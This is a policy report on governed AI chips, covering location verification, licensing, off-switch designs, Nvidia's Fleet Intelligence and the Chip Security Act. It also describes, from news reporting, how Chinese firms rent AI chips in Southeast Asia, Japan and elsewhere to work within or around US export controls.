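# Renting AI chips abroad as an alternative to tampering with governed chips

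## What is a governed AI chip, and why compare breaking it with renting?

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best known are made by the American company Nvidia and include the H100 and the newer B300. A governed chip is an AI chip with an added mechanism that reports or limits who uses it, where, and for what.

Interest in such mechanisms comes largely from export controls. Under US rules, companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, and companies on a US blacklist, need a licence to buy the most advanced AI chips. This report calls them restricted companies. A restricted company still has ways to get computing power. It can obtain governed chips, for instance through smugglers, and tamper with them until the mechanism no longer works. Or it can rent time on unaltered chips in a third country such as Malaysia,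 over a network or on site, without owning or importing anything. The price of offshore renting relative to that of tampering matters to anyone deciding how strong the mechanisms should be.

### Why the US controls the chips

Training a large model takes an enormous number of multiplications, which AI chips carry out in parallel. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate that the computing power behind the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the previous decade, and give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but advanced AI chips are physical objects that very few companies can design or make. These chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them affects little of the rest of the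 industry.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. O'Gara and colleagues summarize the purpose as limiting military and surveillance use by adversaries. The rules have since changed, and as of early December 2026 the US allows sales to China of the H200, a close relative of the H100, case by case, but not of the next generation, Blackwell, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

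Export controls on AI chips work only if someone can tell what happens after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, lists three abilities the controls assume officials have: checking who uses a chip and for what, detecting chips diverted through third countries, and stopping restricted companies from getting equivalent computing power through cloud services. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Governed chips have been proposed to address smuggling and misuse, but a restricted company that rents chips offshore gets its computing power through cloud services instead.

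Of these problems, smuggling has done the most to bring chip mechanisms into politics. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts his claim with a Financial Times investigation, which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Huang later acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

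### How the rules measure a chip

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses a number called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying this by 8 gives about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800 in the October 2023 rules.

TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers because a chip does more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. The H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, half its 8-bit rate, but its score is practically the same at both lengths (989 × 16 = 15,824). Without the multiplication, one chip would have two very different ratings. Nvidia's data sheets also list a rate twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip over zeros,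 but TPP doesn't use that rate. The score depends on the chip and not its user, so an H100 in Kuala Lumpur scores about 15,800 whoever logs in to it.

### The mechanisms

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software stored on the device) or its enclosure that enforces or verifies a rule about the chip's use. Some proposed mechanisms are much closer to working than others.

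Location verification checks whether a chip is where its owner says it is. In the method Transformer describes, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. Because a smuggler can't shorten the signal's travel time, fooling the server would require extracting the chip's secret key and replying from a machine closer to the landmark.

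This check is the closest to deployment. Engineers have demonstrated it on H100s, which already contain the necessary key. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Other research from the same institute suggested that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Satellite positioning could not replace the check, because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data-centre walls. However, Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the check can locate a chip only to within about 20 miles at best.

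An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip needs to run at full speed. The chip checks the signature itself, and when the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new one. This is still a proposal, which O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing. They describe it as something governments might choose in future if the risks warranted it or if they did not trust the buyer.

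Usage metering means counting the operations a chip performs, so that an outsider can verify how much computing someone did with it. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power use. But Nvidia built them for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware interfaces can reach them, so Ansari rates them the weakest design against a hostile owner. There is no working prototype of a meter that could resist tampering by such an owner. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to spread.

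An off-switch disables a chip, or some essential part of it, on command or when a licence check fails. The most detailed design Ansari discusses, by the researcher James Petrie, combines the switch with a licence and a meter, but it has not been built either. It scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks the licence and can block essential circuits by itself. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a percent. An attacker would face many locks instead of one, but all of them would be exposed across the chip's surface.

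Another design from Petrie and colleagues puts the AI chip and a second processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure, a casing that makes physical interference difficult, or at least impossible to hide. The second processor monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of scattered blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much routing all of the chip's traffic through a second processor would slow it down.

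### What Nvidia offers now

Nvidia says its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers would find a way to use them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). In December 2025 the company repeated the denial and added that its chips have no hardware tracking.

Nvidia does offer software called Fleet Intelligence. The data centre's operator installs a small program on each server, which sends readings on temperature, power use and errors to a cloud service. The service also checks integrity on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin, as Nvidia explained in May 2026. The chip measures its own state and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the device. An Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. H100s can use the monitoring but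 not the integrity check. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool relies on server readings and communication delays to determine location.

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional product. By early November 2026, Nvidia was making monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, eleven days after a new US rule on remote access took effect, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are young cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at that point. Nvidia gave no start date for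 the requirement.

The program makes these governed chips only in a weak sense, because it can read a chip's state but cannot change it. Even if Nvidia learned from the service that some of its chips were in China, it could not switch them off, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. If an operator deleted the program, the reports would presumably stop while the chips kept computing at full speed. Operators keep to the arrangement because they want to buy more chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026) that the company will promise to use the tool if that helps customers get approval.

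### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a matching bill in the House. According to Faisal's summary, the bill would require the Commerce Department to mandate either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent overseas.

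The bill now has a later deadline and looser requirements than when it was introduced. The original allowed 180 days for implementation. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 allows a year from enactment, and it defines a "chip security mechanism" so broadly that software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure would all qualify. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that periodic on-site audits would also qualify, and that an owner who expects an inspection has time to move chips beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is reasonable. The broad definition also means that Commerce could carry out the Act without requiring any change to the chip hardware.

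Industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "burdensome" in July 2025 and asked for a feasibility review first. The feasibility objection now looks weak for location checks. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Foster the requirements were technically doable. The concern that foreign customers will avoid chips they believe the US can track is harder to dismiss.

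In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, and Beijing denounced the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. As of 4 December 2026 the Act was close to passage but not yet law, and Congress had not released the final text.

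### Why the cheapest alternative is the benchmark

A government that wants a mechanism to resist a determined attacker has to decide how strong to make it. O'Gara and colleagues ask for protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Ansari thinks absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard and would settle for tamper evidence, on the model of international nuclear inspections. Both answers start from what the attacker is able to do, but a government could also start from what the attacker would find worth paying for.

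A restricted company wants computing power, and a broken chip is only one way of getting it. Take some invented figures. Obtaining a governed chip and running it for its working life costs $50,000, and renting an equivalent unaltered chip abroad for the same period costs $60,000. Breaking the governed chip is then worthwhile only if it costs less than $10,000:

break only if cost to break < cost of renting − cost of owning

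If the designer raises the cost of breaking the chip from $5,000 to $15,000, the company will rent chips in Malaysia instead. Raising the cost further, even to $1 million, has no more effect because the company is already renting. If renting is as cheap as owning, the company has no reason to break the chip at all, and money spent hardening the chip against this company is wasted.

The argument holds only where renting is a real substitute for tampering. It would not work for a military laboratory that will not put its code on a foreign operator's machines, or for a state that wants to hide a training run from treaty inspectors. Smuggled chips without any mechanism and Chinese-made chips are also alternatives, and whichever option is cheapest for equal computing power sets the limit on how much protection is worth buying. If the November 2026 rule makes renting more expensive or harder to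 arrange, stronger protection becomes worth paying for.

There is much more evidence on renting chips abroad than on breaking governed ones. Restricted companies have been observed renting abroad, operators quote prices for it, and BIS wrote its November rule to stop companies from getting round the controls through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries. The evidence on breaking a purpose-built mechanism consists mostly of estimates. The cost of defeating an operating licence or an embedded off-switch on an AI chip isn't known, because those mechanisms are still proposals.

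## How do restricted companies rent AI chips abroad?

An offshore rental usually involves several firms. Nvidia sells the chips to a server maker, which builds them into servers and sells those to an operator. The operator installs the servers in a building it owns or leases. The restricted company, or a firm acting for it, signs a contract to use the servers, transfers its training data to them, trains a model and takes a copy home, while the chips stay abroad.

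The owner of the building may itself be Chinese. In September 2025 the Chinese data-centre firm Zdata Technologies was trying to borrow about $500 million for a site in Johor, southern Malaysia, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Chinese Data Center Firm Zdata Seeks $500 Million Private Loan* (2025). Zdata's clients include the Chinese internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

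Nearly everything public about the rental contracts comes from a few newspaper investigations, mostly in the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. Most of the reporters' sources spoke anonymously, though company announcements and one registry filing confirm parts of the reporting. The known cases are probably a fraction of the total. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI firms rent Nvidia chips overseas in August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. All the deals described below predate 19 November 2026, when the BIS rule on remote access took effect. Until then, US rules generally permitted this kind of renting.

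The deals differ mainly in who signs the contract and for whom the operator buys the chips. A restricted company can sign with a foreign operator itself or have a subsidiary abroad sign. It can also commission an intermediary (a company that buys or leases chips and lets others use them) to acquire and run a set of chips for it alone.

### Renting directly from a foreign operator

In early October 2026, Tencent appeared to have contracted directly with the American cloud company Oracle for roughly 100,000 advanced AI chips in Oracle data centres across Southeast Asia. *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026) described a five-year, $7 billion agreement. Tencent meant to train its next models and its agent tools on the chips.

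Tencent was to pay an estimated 30% upfront, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026). That would be about $2.1 billion. The prepayment protects the operator, which has to pay for chips before any rent comes in. Tencent's capital spending had already risen 176% in the second quarter of 2026, to 53 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion), mainly because of prepayments for computing power and data-centre infrastructure.

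On 5 November, about a month after the deal became public, TechNode's *Oracle reportedly cancels $7 billion Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Oracle had cancelled it after pressure from the Trump administration. Oracle is an American company, and officials evidently did not need the BIS rule, which was still two weeks away, to stop the deal.

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, went to an Indonesian operator instead. The Wall Street Journal traced the hardware in an investigation published in late 2025, which Tom's Hardware and PC Gamer both summarize. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 racks of them, for around $100 million, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which operates them in Jakarta. Each rack of this type, the GB200 NVL72,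 holds 72 Blackwell chips:

32 racks × 72 chips = 2,304 chips

According to the Journal's sources, Indosat bought the racks only after it had secured INF Tech as a customer. INF Tech itself signed for the computing power, so this was direct renting.

Inspur, a Chinese company, owns a third of the parent of Aivres, the supplier. The US government blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over claims that it had worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military. Tom's Hardware reported that lawyers nevertheless considered INF Tech's use of the chips entirely legal at the time, although some people worried that blacklisted companies might do the same. The racks went to Jakarta, where INF Tech got the use of them, so PC Gamer's description of the chips making "their way to China" is misleading.

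### Renting through a subsidiary abroad

The most detailed account of any rental is *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal in June. It concerns a Chinese AI developer whose name is not public.

In July 2024 the developer turned to a data centre in Malaysia through a subsidiary in Singapore. Later that year Nvidia and its vendors began to audit the chips' end users more strictly. The data centre then asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company, which both sides thought might draw less scrutiny, and the developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur. By March 2025 it was renting about 300 servers at the site. Huang and Lin do not give the number of chips, but Nvidia-based servers commonly hold eight, which would make about 2,400, close to the number INF Tech used in Jakarta.

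A corporate registry document supports part of this account, listing three Malaysian citizens as the directors of the Kuala Lumpur company and an offshore holding company as its parent. For the rest, including the size of the rental and the reason for the change of company, Huang and Lin relied on people involved in the planning. Because the developer is anonymous, outsiders cannot check how the training went or how good the model was. Neither the US Commerce Department nor Malaysia's trade ministry responded to the Journal. Within a week the Malaysian government was looking into the report, according to an AFP story in Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

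When a restricted company rents chips through a local subsidiary, the subsidiary's name is on the contract, but the same people use the chips and the same company pays for them. Audits that check only the customer's name can miss this. Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule applies based on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

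### Commissioning an intermediary

Some tenants take over machines that are already in place. Unnamed sources told Huang and Lin that early in 2025 a Beijing technology firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had earmarked for an American cloud company. A customer that wants thousands of the newest chips will often need someone else to buy them first, and the buyer will want a committed customer before spending the money.

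Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, is one of the few participants in these rentals who have given an account and agreed to be named. He told the Journal that in January 2025 he put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers to lease them out. The fund's manager lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Ooi recalled hearing that "we should move fast before the rules tighten up".

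That fund had several customers, but an intermediary can also do the same for just one. Datasection, a company listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, appears to have done this for Tencent. It sold data analytics and marketing services until it moved into AI infrastructure in 2024. In December 2025 the Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, reported that Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer, which would use a significant part of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips. The customer dealt with Datasection through a third party. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the customer was Tencent.

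Datasection has disclosed much of this itself, but not the user's name. It announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips for data centres in Osaka and Sydney and described the user as "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers", according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, which summarizes a Barron's report. For the Sydney site, Datasection agreed to buy 1,250 servers containing 10,000 B300 chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer Inventec, according to Lee and Chen's *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*. Benzinga (2025) reported that the Osaka site uses the slightly older B200, which Datasection owns and rents out.

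Unnamed sources identified Tencent. Barron's also named the company, citing someone who had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan. When Barron's asked Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, he replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", as quoted by Asianet Newsable. The case is fairly strong because two newspapers named Tencent and Ishihara declined to deny it, but it is not documented. If they are right, the Sydney chips went from Nvidia to Inventec to Datasection, which supplied their computing power to Tencent through the third party.

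MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025) gives figures that suggest why an intermediary would take this on. Datasection bought 5,000 B200 chips for $272 million and had a three-year contract worth $406 million, with options to extend. If the contract covers those chips alone, three years of rent comes to about one and a half times their purchase price. Datasection has to pay for electricity, space, staff and borrowing out of the difference, but it still owns the chips at the end. (MEXC also places all 15,000 chips in Japan, which does not fit the Sydney order.)

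Datasection, a small company, had revenue of 33.6 billion yen (about $217 million) in the year to March 2026, more than ten times the previous year's, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). Nearly all of the growth came from AI infrastructure. The company forecast revenue of 162.2 billion yen for the following year.

ByteDance's arrangement in Malaysia is bigger than Datasection's, but it was still mostly a plan when the Wall Street Journal reported it on 12 March 2026. According to Reuters' summary of the Journal's report, ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, to install about 500 Blackwell racks with roughly 36,000 B200 chips, at a likely cost of more than $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware reported that Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster and would buy the racks from Aivres, the server maker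 that had supplied Indosat.

These terms came from people familiar with the matter. An Aolani spokesman told the Journal that the company was operating with about $100 million of hardware, The Standard reported. That is 4% of the planned total. Aolani also told Reuters that it complies fully with export rules, and Nvidia said it had no objection. The $2.5 billion is best taken as a rough figure, because it works out to about $5 million a rack, while Indosat reportedly paid about $3 million a rack for the same type.

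An intermediary with a single Chinese customer is easy to spot from its accounts because most of its revenue comes from that customer. Nvidia reportedly made use of this in early November 2026, when it told cloud customers abroad that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A firm that exists to serve ByteDance or Tencent would need other customers of similar size to meet that condition.

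### Getting the data in and the model out

Once the servers are running, the customer has to get its training data to them. Most cloud customers upload data over the internet. The Chinese developer in Huang and Lin's report decided that this would take too long and sent people instead. In early March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. (Some retellings give 4.8 petabytes, apparently by counting 80 terabytes for each drive.)

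The engineers thought an internet transfer could take months. The time depends on the speed of the connection:

transfer time = amount of data ÷ connection speed

Sending 80 terabytes takes 74 days at a steady 100 megabits per second, about the speed of an ordinary home broadband line, and a little over a week at one gigabit per second. A flight from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur takes about six hours. The estimate of months makes sense only if the developer expected a slow link out of China or planned to send more data than it finally took.

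Before carrying the data abroad, the engineers spent more than eight weeks in China refining the data sets and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data had left the country. A company training on its own machines at home can fix a fault in its data partway through and restart the same day. The engineers in Malaysia could presumably make small corrections on site, but a new data set would have required another trip. They had made at least one such trip the year before, with all the drives in a single piece of luggage.

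The trained model is much easier to move than the training data. Training uses the data to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and the finished model consists of those numbers without the data. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 200 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes. The engineers brought home several hundred gigabytes, including the model's parameters, which was less than a hundredth of what they had taken out. Even the slow connection that would need 74 days to transfer the training data could transfer 400 gigabytes in about nine hours.

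Some renters can leave their models abroad. ByteDance planned to use the Malaysian chips for research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide, according to The Decoder. When a company runs a finished model for customers abroad, requests and answers can travel between those customers and the data centre without passing through China. A company that keeps its work abroad permanently also doesn't need to carry data in suitcases, but it must maintain staff and data outside China.

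### How renting differs from smuggling

A smuggler takes the chips into China, usually by hiding their destination. In February 2025, Singapore authorities accused three people of lying about the final destination of Nvidia servers worth millions of dollars. In a rental, the operator keeps the chips in the country the supplier shipped them to, and only data, instructions and results cross the border. Before the November 2026 rule, that difference usually kept the renter within US law, whereas sending the same chips to China without a licence broke it.

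The distinction is less clear when a subsidiary or an intermediary is between the operator and the real user. Several layers of companies typically separate the Chinese user from Nvidia, and Huang and Lin point out that this makes it hard to tell whether anyone is breaking US rules or guidance. Smugglers falsify paperwork about where servers are going, whereas in the Malaysian case the servers were where they were supposed to be and the Kuala Lumpur company obscured who was using them. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told the Journal that remote access by Chinese companies was "something we were consistently concerned about".

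Some restricted companies seem to have turned to renting because enforcement has made smuggling harder. People in the industry told Huang and Lin in 2025 that getting hardware into China had become more difficult, partly because of US pressure, and that Chinese developers were taking their data to Southeast Asia and the Middle East instead.

A company with smuggled chips can run them for as long as they last, on any job, with no operator able to see or stop the work. A renter gets the chips for a fixed term, three years in the Datasection contract and five in Oracle's, and depends on the operator to honour it. But the operator repairs the machines and can buy the newest ones openly, with Nvidia's support, and a renter that no longer needs the chips can let the contract run out.

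Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that remotely provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. By 2 December, three large customers, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, were already adjusting by moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese-made alternatives, according to four unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

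## Where is the rented capacity, and how much is there?

About two-thirds of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is in Southeast Asia, according to Garcia Herrero (2026), *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. The total they rent abroad is probably around one million H100-equivalents, though the most detailed public estimate ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100, so a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5.

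Ministers and property consultants usually publish totals for electrical capacity in megawatts (MW), not numbers of chips. These totals cover the power that data centres can draw or have signed up to draw later. The number of AI chips installed is lower than that power would allow, because data centres also run online shops, social networks and file storage, and some of the space is empty or unbuilt. Restricted companies use only some of the installed chips.

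Nobody publishes that last number for any country in the region. About 84% of data centres in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, are colocation sites, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. The landlord doesn't need to know who logs in to the tenants' servers.

### Malaysia

On 4 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). This is probably what the sites could draw once they are finished and full. It can't be power in use, because *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of the whole Asia-Pacific region outside China at about 15,000 MW at the end of 2026.

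Operators have a reason to contract for more electricity than they need. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that operators may sign up for large amounts early to lock in the price, because the profit can outweigh the penalty for not using it.

Running capacity is much smaller. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?* put it at about 1,300 MW in mid-2025, with another 3,000 MW under development. In Johor, the southern state where much of the construction is taking place, contracted capacity rose from under 400 MW at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 MW. That figure comes from the research firm Structure Research, which Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* cited in August 2026. Contracted capacity includes space that customers have signed for but don't yet use.

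The mid-2025 figure of 1,300 MW can be turned into a rough number of chips:

number of chips = electrical capacity × share used for AI ÷ power per chip

Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.3 kW a chip. Cooling, networking and storage might add half as much again, which makes roughly 2 kW. Suppose that half of Malaysia's capacity ran AI servers:

1,300,000 kW × 0.5 ÷ 2 kW = 325,000 H100s

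The one-half figure is a guess, and the result changes in proportion to it. The type of chip matters nearly as much. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 130 kW, or 2.7 kW per chip with the same allowance for cooling and other overhead. The same power would run about 240,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to some 600,000 H100s. If every site were devoted to AI, the minister's 23,500 MW would run nearly 12 million H100s under the earlier H100 assumptions. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the leading chip designers had supplied computing power equal to 20 million H100s worldwide.

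Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of data-centre capacity in Malaysia and Thailand is linked to China, based on known owners and tenants. If Chinese companies used 45% of the chips in the example, they would have had between about 146,000 and 270,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia in mid-2025. But a Chinese-owned data centre can have other tenants, and a Chinese tenant may use its space to run a shopping site rather than train a model. Mustaffa's source thought that about half of the power operators had signed for in advance was reserved for Chinese clients. That share is close to Garcia Herrero's estimate, but it describes future capacity.

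ByteDance probably accounts for a large part of the Chinese share. Bridge and DayOne hold 35% of the capacity of ASEAN's ten largest operators, and Garcia Herrero traces their ties to China mainly to ByteDance. Sales records for the chips would not be enough to establish who uses them, because some of the biggest buyers are middlemen who buy for others. *Middlemen emerge as ASEAN's No. 2 AI compute buyers* (Ho, 2026) ranks middlemen second among the region's buyers of AI chips and also lists the online retailer Shopee and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL among the biggest.

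Malaysia's permit rule for AI chips covers shipping servers from Johor to Shenzhen, for example, but not renting them out in Johor for use over a network. In June 2025 The Diplomat pointed out that the country's Strategic Trade Act did not list Nvidia servers as controlled goods, so operators could rent them to almost anyone. On 14 July 2025 the trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. The ministry relied on a catch-all clause in the Act that requires anyone who knows or suspects that goods will be misused to notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving them.

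### Singapore and Indonesia

Singapore seems to matter more for contracts than for housing chips. The share of Nvidia's revenue billed there rose from about 15% in late 2023 to around 22%, according to Wallstreetcn, but less than 1% of the equipment stayed in the country. Nvidia says that a billing address in Singapore does not mean delivery there. Some of the subsidiaries and intermediaries through which Chinese companies rent chips are also based in Singapore.

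Garcia Herrero puts the China-linked share of live capacity across Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia at 32%. Since the share in Malaysia and Thailand is above 45%, Singapore and Indonesia together must be below 32%. The four-country share could reach 63%, but only if every unidentified tenant is Chinese.

The best-documented case in Indonesia is INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta, which equals about 5,800 H100s. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, argues that this is enough to adapt an advanced model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Tan is right about INF Tech, but the argument would not apply to ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, which would equal about 90,000 H100s, close to what a leading developer uses.

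### Thailand, Kimi K3 and the August 2026 review

Thailand has a high estimated Chinese share but few documented rentals. The best-known case is an accusation about Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The model scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, wrote on X that Moonshot had trained its models on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get round US export controls.

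Kratsios did not name the party in Thailand that provided access. China's foreign ministry replied the next day in general terms, crediting China's progress to self-reliance and openness. Without knowing the operator, the contract or the number of chips, outsiders can't tell how much of Kimi K3's training took place in Thailand.

The model's quality doesn't settle the matter either, because Kratsios also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training its model on the outputs of another, in this case Anthropic's best. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, considers distillation a key reason Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind American ones even though the US has about 16 times as much computing power for training.

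A few days after the post, the enforcement arm of BIS began reviewing how Chinese companies reach Nvidia chips overseas. Bloomberg reported the review in early August. According to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, officials were compiling one list of countries with black markets that send chips into China, and another of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. Export-control enforcement routinely deals with smuggling, but the second list mostly covered places where companies were doing lawful business, because the review began before the November rule.

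The review was also a change of direction, because the Commerce Department had earlier shelved several draft rules, including one that would have restricted chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand over concerns about diversion. According to Bloomberg, Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the department.

Alibaba's arrangement in Malaysia shows how hard it is to compile such a list. The company gets access to Nvidia chips there through Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm. According to documents that Bloomberg reviewed, it deals with Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell company. An entity in the Cayman Islands controls the shell, and Alibaba ultimately owns that entity. Alibaba's name might therefore not appear on Megaspeed's customer list. On 24 November 2026, five days after the new rule took effect, the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand over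 suspected diversion of chips.

### Japan and other countries

Japan's known capacity comes mainly from Datasection's reported arrangement with Tencent. The arrangement's 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka and Sydney would equal about 37,500 H100s, several times the size of INF Tech's cluster. Garcia Herrero says that deals in Japan have come under review since the November rule, and that ByteDance's data centres in Finland might also fall under it.

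Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States, which Tan described as legal as of May 2026. Tan thinks some probably do, but that Chinese companies prefer other countries because the US government has more power to collect intelligence at home. Little information about this is public.

### The Gulf

Gulf states are promoting their energy and capital to attract AI developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). But data centres there have long faced US licensing requirements that those in Johor did not. Before 2025, many Middle Eastern countries already needed a US licence for any quantity of advanced chips, according to *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). The US government could therefore attach conditions before any servers arrived.

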